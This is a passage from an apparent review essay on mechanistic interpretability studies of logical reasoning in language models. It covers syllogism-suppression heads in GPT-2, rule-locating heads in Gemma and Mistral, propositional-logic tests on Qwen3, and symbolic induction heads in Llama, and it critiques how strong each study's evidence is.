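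Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words to see whether the circuit depends on what a syllogism is about. One set of prompts had true premises, such as those about mortal men, and the other had false ones, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are".

Removing the circuit lowered performance on both sets. The circuit alone recovered much of the model's performance when the premises were true, but did not restore the original level when they were false. Kim and colleagues infer that the model also uses other heads in that case, and that these encode beliefs about the world.

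In a further test, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject, replacing "men" with another word, for example, which should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". When the terms were letters, the average logit difference did not change. When they were words, it fell by 0.66, about three times its original value, although the effect varied a lot between prompts. They call this contamination, meaning that knowledge from pretraining interferes with a circuit that would otherwise ignore content.

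The subject clearly matters, but the test does not show which heads, if any, it influences. Knowledge about pilots might change what head 11.10 does, or it might reach the output by a separate route and leave the circuit unchanged, and the test does not distinguish between the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both a direct path and a two-step path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so separate routes to an answer do occur.

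The false premises also make scoring B more awkward. If a model completes the second example with "people", the sentence is true and follows from the premises, but the measure counts it as a mistake. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for the valid completion that is also true. But this can't explain everything that other researchers have observed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews studies in which language models choosing among conclusions tended to favour plausible ones, whether or not they were valid.

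### Fifteen forms of syllogism

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that 24 of the 256 possible forms of syllogism are valid. Fifteen of these remain valid even if nothing falls under one of the terms, and Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all fifteen. The table gives the accuracy for each form and whether the supposedly wrong answer, B, would also follow from the premises.

| Premises | Conclusion | Does B also follow? | Accuracy | Circuit |
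|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C | yes | 67% | necessary and sufficient |
| Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C | yes | 43% | necessary and sufficient |
| Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C | yes | 84% | necessary and sufficient |
| All B are A. Some B are C. | Some A are C | yes | 68% | necessary and sufficient |
| All B are A. Some C are B. | Some A are C | yes | 68% | necessary and sufficient |
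| All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C | no | 59% | necessary |
| All A are B. No C are B. | No A are C | no | 8% | neither |
| No A are B. All C are B. | No A are C | yes | 4% | neither |
| No B are A. All C are B. | No A are C | yes | 24% | neither |
| Some A are B. No B are C. | Some A are not C | no | 18% | necessary |
| Some A are B. No C are B. | Some A are not C | no | 9% | neither |
| Some B are A. No B are C. | Some A are not C | no | 53% | necessary |
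| Some B are A. No C are B. | Some A are not C | no | 53% | necessary |
| Some A are not B. All C are B. | Some A are not C | yes | 24% | neither |
| All B are A. Some B are not C. | Some A are not C | no | 22% | necessary |

Kim and colleagues point out that the circuit is necessary and sufficient in all four forms where accuracy is at least 60 percent, and take this as evidence that it transfers. But negation predicts where the circuit is sufficient better than accuracy does. The circuit is sufficient in exactly the five forms without "no" or "not", and in one of those the model is right only 43 percent of the time. B would also follow logically in all five, and accuracy never reaches 60 percent in the forms where B would not follow.

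The table also contains pairs of syllogisms that mean the same thing. "No B are C" is equivalent to "No C are B", yet after "All A are B" this change of wording reduces accuracy from 59 to 8 percent. "Some A are B" is equivalent to "Some B are A", but when the second premise is "All B are C", accuracy is 43 percent with the first wording and 84 percent with the second. A mechanism that responded to logical form would treat both syllogisms in each pair the same way.

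Long induction may explain much of this. A first premise such as "Some A are B" contains the words "A are" followed by B, so the heads that copy B can match those words. "Some B are A" doesn't contain them in that order. When the first premise is worded the second way, reversing the second premise makes no difference in the two cases where its meaning stays the same (68 and 68 percent, 53 and 53). B occurs twice in all fifteen forms, so the model's success depends on how strongly the prompt triggers copying of B as well as on the suppression of B.

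### Other sizes and families

Kim and colleagues found similar patterns of suppression in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, although Small was too inaccurate for the later stages to look the same. GPT-2 XL, the largest, did worse on letters and better on words, and more of its heads seemed to be involved. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on world knowledge. That would fit these results, but other explanations are possible.

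In other model families, Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed a similar flow of information, while Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters showed erratic patterns. In Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, suppression occurs at the last token instead of at C. A version of GPT-2 Medium that other researchers had fine-tuned on argumentative texts was almost indistinguishable from the original, so the circuit probably comes from pretraining. The evidence for all these models consists of patching scores and logit-lens patterns, and Kim and colleagues selected each model's suppression head by hand. The comparison therefore shows that suppression is common, but provides weaker evidence that the whole circuit is.

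### Is suppressing a repeated word a way of reasoning?

Kim and colleagues conclude that language models learn "transferable content-independent reasoning mechanisms", but that these mechanisms contain no abstract logical primitives, because world knowledge can contaminate them. The first claim is reasonable if it means that the same heads do the same thing for any letters or numbers. The second is probably right too, but contamination is a poor reason for it. People are also more willing to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe, and this doesn't show that they have no grasp of logic. The different scores for equivalent wordings are better evidence that the models lack abstract logical primitives.

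Suppressing the middle term has some logical basis. The middle term of a syllogism is the one that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, so a person who knows that a syllogism is valid can find its conclusion by crossing out the repeated term and joining the other two. But suppression does not check whether the syllogism is valid. Validity depends on words such as "all", "some" and "no" and on the order of the terms, and Kim and colleagues found nothing in the circuit that uses these to check validity.

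The model also uses much of the circuit for tasks that need no deduction. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) also studied GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. When the model completes a sentence about two people who went out together, head 19.1 attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, and it is the most important head for the result. Head 15.14 copies names in that task and colours in another. The four induction heads and heads 9.9, 11.1 and 14.14 recur in a task where the model has to give a war an end year later than its start year. Nine of the fourteen heads that Kim and colleagues name in the stages of their circuit contribute to at least one of these tasks. Head 11.10 is not among the nine, so it could still be more specialised.

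Models seem to learn a general pattern of copying a word and then suppressing it from ordinary text. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested three sizes of Pythia, again on the task of naming the person mentioned once. Early in training, heads that copy the repeated name dominated. After 2,000 steps, Pythia 160M chose the right name only 32 percent of the time, even as its general predictions were improving. A suppressing head developed later. Putting the mature version of that one head into the early models produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

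A network could build a logical rule out of general-purpose parts, so reuse alone does not disqualify a mechanism. Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, describe a mechanism in GPT-2 Small that is closer to such a rule. Given "Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is", several heads lower the score of "true", and MLPs then raise the score of "false", a word that is not in the prompt. One of these heads, 10.7, was already known from the task with Mary and John. However, a rule of negation would work in both directions, and when the prompt contains "false", the model often keeps "false" instead of switching to "true".

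All fifteen forms that Kim and colleagues tested are valid, so their experiments can't distinguish transitivity from suppressing the repeated word. Corrupting the middle term makes a syllogism invalid, but it also removes the repetition. Davies's test requires invalid cases that keep the repetition. The following prompts include one such case and two valid cases in which suppression gives little or no help.

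| Prompt | Completions that follow | What suppression alone favours |
|---|---|---|
| All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are | B | C |
| All A are B. All B are C. All D are C. Therefore, all A are | B or C | D |
| All A are B. All B are C. All D are E. Therefore, all A are | B or C | C, D or E equally |

The first prompt differs from Barbara by one word. If all pilots are people and some people are blond, it doesn't follow that any pilot is blond. The middle term is undistributed, meaning that neither premise covers every B. The letters are in the same order as in Barbara, so a head that responds only to repetition should suppress B just as strongly. The second prompt adapts the method of Nainani and colleagues by repeating the right answer. In the third, C and E each end a premise and neither is repeated, but only C is connected to A.

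The experimenter would have to measure what head 11.10 does in each case as well as record the answers, because some later head might override the suppression and lead the model to answer B to the first prompt. Nainani and colleagues' results suggest that this is worth checking, since GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name about 89 percent of the time when both names were repeated, which the simple account of its circuit could not explain.

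GPT-2 Medium may be too weak for these tests, since it gets a third of the simplest syllogisms wrong and could fail the new prompts for many reasons. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 large language models, and some judged the logic of syllogisms perfectly. Models like these must do more than suppress a repeated word, and would be a better place to look for a rule that distinguishes "All B are C" from "Some B are C".

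## Rules stated in the prompt of Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Syllogisms express their conditionals implicitly, through the word "all", but researchers have also studied larger models on prompts that state conditionals outright. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B (7B means 7 billion parameters) small problems with two rules and three facts. One problem has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A and D are true, B is false, and the model has to find the truth value of C. After a few solved examples, it must write a minimal proof, here "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

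The analysis concentrates on the first token of the proof, the letter A. To produce it, the model must find the rule about C and identify the relevant fact before writing anything. When the models got an "or" problem wrong, the error was always at this token. Mistral-7B gave correct proofs for about 70 percent of the "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B for about 83 percent. Both did worse when the rule contained "and", so Hong and colleagues analysed them only on "or" problems. Gemma-2-27B scored 86 percent on a mixture of "or" and "and" problems.

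### From the question to the letter A

To find the heads responsible, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E, which changes the first letter of the proof from A to D, and patched the output of each head. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so this method can detect only heads that act at the question or later. In Gemma-2-9B they found 13 heads in layers 19 to 30, with four functions between them.

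The computation starts at the C in the question, where head 19.11 (layer 19, head 11) gives more than 85 percent of its attention to the C at the end of "A or B implies C". (The attention shares given here leave out attention to the solved examples.) This rule-locating head adds information about the rule to the vector at the question's C. Head 23.6, a mover head, copies this information to the colon that ends the prompt. It gives about half of its attention to the question's C, roughly five times as much as to any other token. Only patching its values changes the answer, so it seems to copy from the same position whatever the question is.

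At the colon, head 26.12, which Hong and colleagues call a fact-processing head, gives about 60 percent of its attention to the sentence "A is true". Then head 30.9, a decision head, gives about 80 percent of its attention to one token, the correct letter A, and the model writes A.

Hong and colleagues checked that head 19.11 finds the rule by its content. They patched in only the keys from a prompt with the two rules swapped, which should make the head attend to the wrong rule. The model's preference for the right answer dropped, and the keys of the rule-locating heads had the largest effect.

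They then tested whether the 13 heads are sufficient by replacing every other head's activations with those from the prompt about E. The table gives the resulting logit difference between A and D as a share of the intact model's. A score of 1 means that A's logit exceeds D's by as much as in the intact model, and −1 means that D's exceeds A's by that amount.

| Circuit | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
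|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

These figures are impressive for a handful of heads, and two models from different companies have much the same circuit. But the scores compare A with D, which belong to different rules. A network that found the right rule and then picked between A and B at random would also score A above D on average.

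Choosing between A and B is the step that depends on what "or" means, and the evidence about it is weaker. Hong and colleagues swapped the truth values of A and B, which changes the first letter of the proof from A to B, and patched the keys at the facts. In Mistral, patching the key shared by four heads, two of them fact-processing heads, gave a score of 0.34, well above any other key. Patching the decision heads' queries gave up to 0.28, while patching their keys did almost nothing. So the decision heads seem to receive the choice of fact through their queries rather than read the truth values themselves, though scores of about 0.3 leave much of the choice unexplained.

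After the model writes "A is true", it has to write out the rule, and it uses the rule-locating and decision heads again to find it. In Davies's terms, these heads are a common cause at both steps and across problems with different letters.

MLPs seem to matter little. Patching them mostly gave scores below 0.1, except in the first layer, where other work suggests the MLP is more or less part of looking up the tokens. But these results don't show that MLPs play no part in logic. The first token of the proof is a letter already in the prompt, so the model only has to select and copy it, which is what attention does. The sufficiency test also left all the MLPs running. MLPs did contribute when GPT-2 Small had to supply the word "false", which was not in its prompt.

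### "And", "or" and a model with three layers

Gemma-2-27B has the same four kinds of heads, plus some that attend to the logical operator. When A is true and B is false, changing "or" to "and" makes "B is false" the relevant fact and leaves C undetermined. Heads 23.13 and 23.31 attend to the "and" or "or" in the rule the question is about, and they have the strongest direct effects on the decision heads when the operator changes. The larger model also does more in parallel, since some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly.

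Hong and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B only on "or", so it never had to tell the operators apart and could have answered by looking for a true letter in the right rule. We therefore can't say whether it has operator heads, though the paper treats them as a difference between the two Gemma models. Gemma-2-27B needed something closer to a rule of inference, because the same two facts support different conclusions under "and" and "or". Its operator heads show where the operator enters the computation, but we don't yet know how the decision heads combine it with the truth values.

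For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers, three heads per layer and no MLPs only on a longer version of these problems, where each conclusion takes two rules in succession. It got every test proof right, but its parts had less distinct roles. If the question is about the chain without an operator, a linear probe at the question position can read the proof's first letter after the second layer with over 97 percent accuracy, and the third layer mainly passes it on. If the question is about the chain with "and" or "or", the first two layers produce only a partial answer, which is a true letter for "or" and a false one for "and". The third layer then works out which letter the proof should start with.

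The third layer needs information about which kind of question was asked. Hong and colleagues averaged the second layer's attention output at the question over 1,000 problems about the chain without an operator. When they subtracted this average in 500 problems of that kind, the model consistently began the proof for the other chain. When they added it in problems about the chain with an operator, the third layer attended to the question, as it does for the chain without one, but the first letter was wrong more than 90 percent of the time. This is presumably because the second layer had not already computed the answer for the chain without an operator. A probe for that answer in such problems never exceeded 32.7 percent accuracy.

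This average is close to an explicit state, because it represents something, later heads read it, and changing it changes what the model infers. But it represents the type of question and which of the two stated chains to use, rather than modus ponens, which both chains would need.

### Eleven laws of propositional logic

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers more of logic. It tests Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts built around 11 logical laws. For example, given that A is true, B is false and C = (¬A or ¬B), where ¬ means "not", the model has to say whether C is true without writing any steps. Two-step problems use the value of one formula in another. Each problem has two versions, one with the facts at the start and one with them at the end.

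The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the two Qwen3 models, with one- and two-step problems combined. T and F in the formulas mean "true" and "false".

| Law | Example formula | 8B, facts first | 14B, facts first | 8B, facts last | 14B, facts last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A and T | 91.4 | 96.7 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Domination | A and F | 95.9 | 88.6 | 62.5 | 50.3 |
| Idempotence | A and A | 92.1 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
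| Double negation | ¬(¬A) | 84.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 70.3 |
| Excluded middle | A or ¬A | 98.7 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 51.4 |
| Contradiction | A and ¬A | 64.0 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 48.1 |
| Commutativity | A and B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| Associativity | (A and B) and C | 92.1 | 99.0 | 61.8 | 76.0 |
| Distributivity | A and (B or C) | 72.8 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 88.8 |
| De Morgan | ¬A or ¬B | 80.4 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 100.0 |
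| Absorption | A and (A or B) | 84.8 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 |

The prompts are not well suited to testing whether any of these laws has its own mechanism, because no formula in the table requires the law it is listed under. De Morgan's law, for instance, states that "¬(A and B)" and "¬A or ¬B" always have the same truth value. The example contains only the second formula, which a model can evaluate by looking up A and B, negating both and applying "or". One general procedure for evaluating formulas would be enough for all 11 laws. None of the laws involves a conditional, so the study is not about modus ponens.

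The accuracies give some reason to doubt that the Qwen3 models have separate laws. "A or ¬A" is true whatever A is, so a model that had the law of excluded middle could ignore the facts, and their position wouldn't affect its accuracy. Yet moving the facts to the end lowers the 14B model's accuracy from 86.1 to 51.4 percent. The model also does poorly on "A and ¬A", which is always false. This evidence is only behavioural, and the two-step problems make it harder to interpret, but the results look more like difficulty evaluating the formula than use of a stored law.

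Chen and colleagues found that all four models rely on the parts of the prompt in the same order. They took one part at a time (facts, formula or query) and, layer by layer, replaced the output of the heads and MLPs there with an average over the prompt. The facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the query in late ones. The order was the same when the facts came last, so the layout of the prompt does not explain it.

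Patching single tokens showed that, with the facts first, most of the effect came from the tokens that end each part, namely the truth value at the end of a fact, the last token of the formula and the last token of the query. With the facts last, the formula's last token had no effect. It couldn't have had any, because the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in a fact, and the facts came after the formula.

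Chen and colleagues also sorted heads by what they attend to. Some attend to the commas between parts, some gather information within a part, and some attend back to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, disabling the 64 most important truth-value heads reduced the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one by 0.74 on average. Disabling 64 random heads without any of these roles raised it by 0.04. The roles were much less distinct in the other families. Llama's accuracy fell to about 55 percent whichever kind of head the researchers disabled, and Mistral's performance dropped sharply even when they disabled random heads.

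These findings describe how information travels, and the same route might serve a task without logic, such as looking up two prices and adding them. Chen and colleagues did not test this. They classified heads over all the laws together, and they acknowledge not knowing what the MLPs compute, which could include Boolean operations specific to a rule. The only finding that distinguishes between laws is that the late layers depended more on the original fact tokens for harder combinations of law and number of steps, with an average correlation of 0.45.

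There is also a problem with the selection of prompts. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the model answered both the clean and the corrupted prompt correctly. That makes sense for patching, but the share of such pairs ranges from 77 percent for Qwen3-14B to 35 percent for Mistral-7B, both with the facts first. Someone who guessed independently on each prompt would get both right about 25 percent of the time. Suppose, as a rough model, that a network really solves a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The share $d$ with two correct answers is then

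$$d = k + \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - k).$$

For Mistral, $d = 0.351$ gives $k \approx 0.13$, so about three-fifths of the pairs in its analysis would be lucky guesses, compared with about a tenth for Qwen3-8B. Real networks don't guess uniformly at random, and one that leans towards "True" would get fewer pairs right by luck. Even so, the results for Mistral and Llama are much weaker evidence about successful reasoning than those for Qwen3.

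### Choosing premises and rules in a written proof

Nguyen and colleagues studied proofs that the model writes out in full. Their prompts contain a list of numbered rules and facts, together with solved examples. At each step, the model lists the known facts, chooses one or more premises, gives the number of a rule and writes the conclusion. If O is known and Rule 2 is "If O then U", the model can write O, then Rule 2, then U. The study included Llama-3.1-8B, three Qwen3 models and Microsoft's phi-4.

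To see where the difficulty lies, Nguyen and colleagues fed correct proofs to four of the models and recorded the probability of each token. Most tokens had a high probability. The lower probabilities occurred mainly where a model had to choose a premise, stop or add another premise, or choose which rule to apply.

For each of these decisions, Nguyen and colleagues changed something in the prompt that should alter the choice. In one example, the model has just chosen L, and Rule 3 is "If L then N". In the corrupted prompt, Rule 2 is "If L then N" and Rule 3 has an unproved condition, so the model should write 2 instead of 3. They then patched heads at the token just before the choice, ranking the heads on one set of problems and testing them on another. The best 30 heads for each decision, about 3 percent of the 1,024 in Llama, restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing premises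 and rules, and 60 to 85 percent for stopping. In Llama, a single head recovered over 30 percent of the difference for choosing a rule.

The heads that read the facts and rules are in earlier layers, and their work is more spread out. Restoring the best of them usually recovered much less, probably because other heads carry the same information.

Disabling the heads had a drastic effect. For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues set the outputs of the five most important reading heads and the five most important deciding heads to zero (eight of each in phi-4), which is about 1 percent of all heads. The table shows the percentage of correct proof steps that remained, and how many outputs still followed the required format when the heads for all three decisions were off. With no heads disabled, Llama gets about 50 percent of steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65 percent.

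| Model | Rule-choosing heads off | Premise-choosing heads off | Stopping heads off | All off | Valid format, all off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 15.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 100 |
| phi-4 | 8.4 | 36.3 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 100 |

Disabling the same number of random heads, even from the same layers, did far less damage. With the targeted heads disabled, every model except Qwen3-4B still produced proofs that looked right but were almost entirely wrong. On two established logic benchmarks, phi-4 and Llama also kept the format in over 94 percent of cases, while the other two models often lost it.

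In one of phi-4's proofs, Rex is a "jompus", an invented kind of creature, and the intact model correctly applies a rule about jompuses. With the heads off, the model applies Rule 1, which is about "numpuses", and then each rule in order up to Rule 7. It seems to count through the rules instead of choosing one. But it still uses what the rules contain. Under Rule 2, every numpus is a tumpus, and the model writes that Rex is a tumpus. It adds this to its list of facts and correctly applies Rule 3 to it. The conclusions turn to gibberish only after that.

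The heads also contribute to tasks other than logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, disabling the heads for one decision had little effect on Qwen3-8B and phi-4 but a larger effect on Llama and Qwen3-4B. Disabling all of them did more damage, though still less than on the logic tests. Some of this damage may be an artefact of setting the heads' outputs to zero. A head that finds the relevant line in a list would be useful for many tasks, so its use outside logic is unsurprising.

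### When the model stops consulting the rule

A rule stated in the prompt can affect a model's output only if information about it moves from the rule's tokens to other positions. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured when this happens in GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. According to the 2026 version, all three models were initially close to guessing on RuleTaker, so the researchers fine-tuned them on it, to between 93 and 96 percent accuracy.

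In one experiment, the prompt says that Dave is nice and that if Dave is nice then he is happy. The researchers replaced the vector at "happy" with one for "great" from another prompt, then asked the model whether Dave is great. When they made the swap in the first layer, GPT-2 answered as if the rule had said "great" in around 50 percent of cases. By layer 6 of 12, the figure was about 5 percent, and it stayed low in later layers. The DeepSeek model started at about 30 percent and dropped around layer 4, and the Gemma model started at about 25 percent and dropped around layer 7.

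Later tokens have probably copied the consequent by then, so altering the original no longer matters. Punctuation tokens may hold part of it. From layer 7 on, GPT-2 could answer well even when Chauhan and colleagues set the vectors of all tokens except the full stops and the question mark to zero. Closing tokens played a similar role in Chen's experiments, but the Gemma model had no layer in which punctuation was both necessary and sufficient. The timing also varies between models. In Gemma-2-9B, the rule-locating heads are still reading the rule in layers 19 to 23 of its 42 layers.

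In the same experiment on sentences such as "All blue things are nice", the share of answers that agreed with the swapped sentence never fell below about 40 percent in any model or layer. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as the models returning to the predicate in every layer, but it is more likely a baseline. After the last layer, the model no longer uses the vector at "nice", so replacing it there can't change the answer. If 40 percent of the answers still agree with the swapped sentence, the model would have given those answers without the replacement. The difference between the results for "if" and "all" may therefore come from the questions and not from how the models process the two kinds of rule. Chauhan and colleagues also warn that their results may concern how models handle words in general and not reasoning in particular.

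### Where modus ponens would have to be

There is good evidence that these models explicitly represent stated rules. Patching the attention keys at a rule, its content or its consequent changes what the model writes next, and particular heads read that information. But the prompt supplied those rules, whereas an inference rule would have to be in the weights.

The heads in *A Implies B* and in the work on written proofs are the obvious candidates for part of a tacit rule. They do the same job whatever letters appear, and disabling them disrupts a large class of inferences together, as Davies's test requires. But they mostly select the inputs, such as O and "If O then U", rather than draw the conclusion U. In Nguyen's proofs, the model usually predicts U with high confidence by the time it writes it, so the researchers left that token out of their analysis. For the large models, Hong and colleagues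 examined the tokens for the fact and the rule, but not the final token, which states that C is true. Once the model has chosen the right premise and rule, the remaining step may only require copying the end of the rule, which an induction head could do. phi-4's conclusion about the tumpus suggests that this step can still partly work when the choice of rule fails.

That would still be a tacit modus ponens if the whole procedure followed the direction of the conditional, as it did in the two-layer network that Maltoni and Ferrara trained. The question in Hong's problems is always about a letter that a rule ends with, so head 19.11 could be locating a conclusion or just an earlier occurrence of the letter. Nguyen's problems are harder to solve with such a shortcut, because their lists contain rules such as "If J then L" next to "If L then N". To pick the right rule when L is true, a model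 has to distinguish a condition from a conclusion. However, the patching scores compare only two rule numbers, the right answer to the clean prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one, so they don't show whether the same heads exclude the rule that ends in L.

A direct test would replace "A or B implies C" with "C implies A or B", keep the facts, and ask about C. Nothing then follows about C. If head 19.11 still attended to the rule and the model still began its proof with A, the circuit would be a way of finding related sentences. If the head did not attend to the reversed rule, or a later head kept the model from using it, that would be much better evidence that the circuit applies a rule of inference.

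## Whether a rule survives a change of words

A mechanism that implements modus ponens should keep working when every word in the premises changes. Two experiments tested pretrained models for this independence from particular words, with different results. In one, Llama-3.1-70B continued patterns of meaningless syllables, and the researchers concluded that it computes with abstract variables. In the other, three smaller models followed the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The researchers isolated the truth value of the condition, but their findings about the choice of output word were specific to particular words.

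### Continuing a pattern with new syllables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts with three lines, such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe". The model had to complete the last line. The first two lines have the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts had the pattern ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. The items were random tokens, and no two lines of a prompt shared any. An ordinary induction head can't solve this, because it would have to find an earlier "ixe" and there is none. The model got 95 percent right. (Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.)

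Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within a line. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the two match, and copies that item's position in the line rather than the word. The vector at the second "iac" then contains a mark that means "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third item of each complete line and copy its mark. In late layers, retrieval heads use the mark to find the first item of the unfinished line, "ks", and copy it to the output.

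Programmers call this indirection. The variable A is a pointer to a place in the prompt, and the model outputs whatever it finds there.

### Separating a token from its role

In most prompts, changing the pattern also changes the answer, so patching cannot distinguish a head that holds the variable from one that holds the word. Yang and colleagues therefore built prompts in which the pattern changes but the answer stays the same.

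| Prompt | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ABB | ks |
| iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks | ABA | ixe |

An experimenter can patch an activation from the ABB prompt into the first prompt. Both answers are "ks", so an activation that holds the answer word will change nothing. An activation that holds the role "same as the second item" will make the model output "ixe", the second item of the first prompt's last line. The experimenter can also patch from the last prompt in the table, which has the same ABA pattern as the first. In that case, an activation that holds the role has no effect, while one that holds the word changes the answer to "ixe". The score in both cases is the change in the logit difference between "ixe" and "ks".

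The role had an effect at the third item of each complete line in early layers and at the last position of the prompt in middle layers. The word had an effect at the last position in later layers. These results match the three stages. Relatively few heads accounted for each effect. These heads mostly attended to the expected positions, and did so more sharply in the second line than in the first.

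Yang and colleagues then disabled the heads of each kind, starting with those that had the highest scores. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to have the same effect. They call the heads both necessary and sufficient, but by "sufficient" they mean that patching a head changes the answer as predicted. They did not test whether these heads could do the task with the rest of the network disabled.

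With ten complete lines in the prompt, nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families did the task almost perfectly, and all nine had the three kinds of heads in the expected order. Four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. This pattern is good evidence that the heads matter, although the GPT-2 models differ from the others in many other ways.

### How abstract the variables are

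If a head's output represents a variable, it should be similar in two prompts that have the same variable but different words. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between outputs for many pairs of prompts. The table shows how strongly these similarities correlated with those expected if the output represented only the variable, or only the word.

| Heads | Variable | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
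| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the words. But a linear probe that learned to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was right 98 to 99 percent of the time on a completely different set. So part of each output represents the variable in a form that doesn't depend on the words. The outputs also correlated less with the variable when the model answered incorrectly. For the symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on errors.

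The probe shows only that the information is present, and the patching experiments on roles used the same tokens in both prompts. Neither shows that the model can use a state from a prompt with different words. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this in three smaller models. The target prompts had one complete line, which is often too little for these models, and Wessel patched in the outputs of symbolic induction heads from prompts that had ten. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60 to 83 percent, whether the two prompts used the same words or had none in common. In Gemma-2-2B, a patch from a prompt with different words had only 69 percent of the effect of one from a prompt with the same words, and in Qwen3-4B only 52 percent. These two models seem to mix the pattern with something specific to the tokens.

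Wessel also used prompts containing only the unfinished line, so nothing in the text favoured either pattern. In Gemma, patching seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from an ABA prompt made the model repeat the first item in 56 percent of cases, up from 1 percent. Patching from an ABB prompt made it repeat the second item in 73 percent of cases, up from 8 percent. The words on the line were the same each time, so the patched state determined which pattern the model followed.

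These states are related to function vectors, which were described in earlier research. A function vector is an average of head outputs over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, and adding it to a new prompt makes the model do that task. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, the symbolic induction score correlated at 0.86 with a measure of how much a head contributes to function vectors, but only at 0.11 with the usual measure for induction heads. In Gemma, Wessel added one such vector to the unfinished line and raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 percent. Because the vector is an average over prompts with random words, it can carry little information about the words in any one of them. The effect still depended on the retrieval heads, and accuracy fell to 13 percent when Wessel disabled them.

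### From patterns to premises

None of this is deduction, because two lines having the pattern ABA does not imply that the third will. "ks" is only a sensible guess. The prompt contains no conditional, and the task does not involve judging validity. A mechanism is also not logical just because it works independently of particular words. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes ordinary induction heads as copying largely regardless of content, and what they copy need not follow from anything.

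The variables may also be simpler than the name suggests. A is always the first item of a line and B always the second, so "variable A" could just mean "column one". Wessel describes the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation". Yang and colleagues used patterns of four items, such as AABA and ABCB, to test what determines where symbolic induction heads attend. The heads' queries and keys reflected an item's position in its line (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) more than the variable that came before it (0.33 and 0.29). These heads seem to attend to the same column in earlier lines rather than compute which variable should follow which.

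The ability to handle content without depending on it does carry over. Modus ponens has to treat P and Q as places that any statement can fill, and a pointer to a place in the prompt would do that. The output of the symbolic induction heads also meets the standard for an explicit rule, since it stands for a pattern, the retrieval heads read it, and changing it changes what the model writes. But the pattern comes from the prompt, much as "A implies B" does in a logic puzzle. The corresponding inference rule would be the mechanism that applies any such pattern to a new line, which is made up of several kinds of heads.

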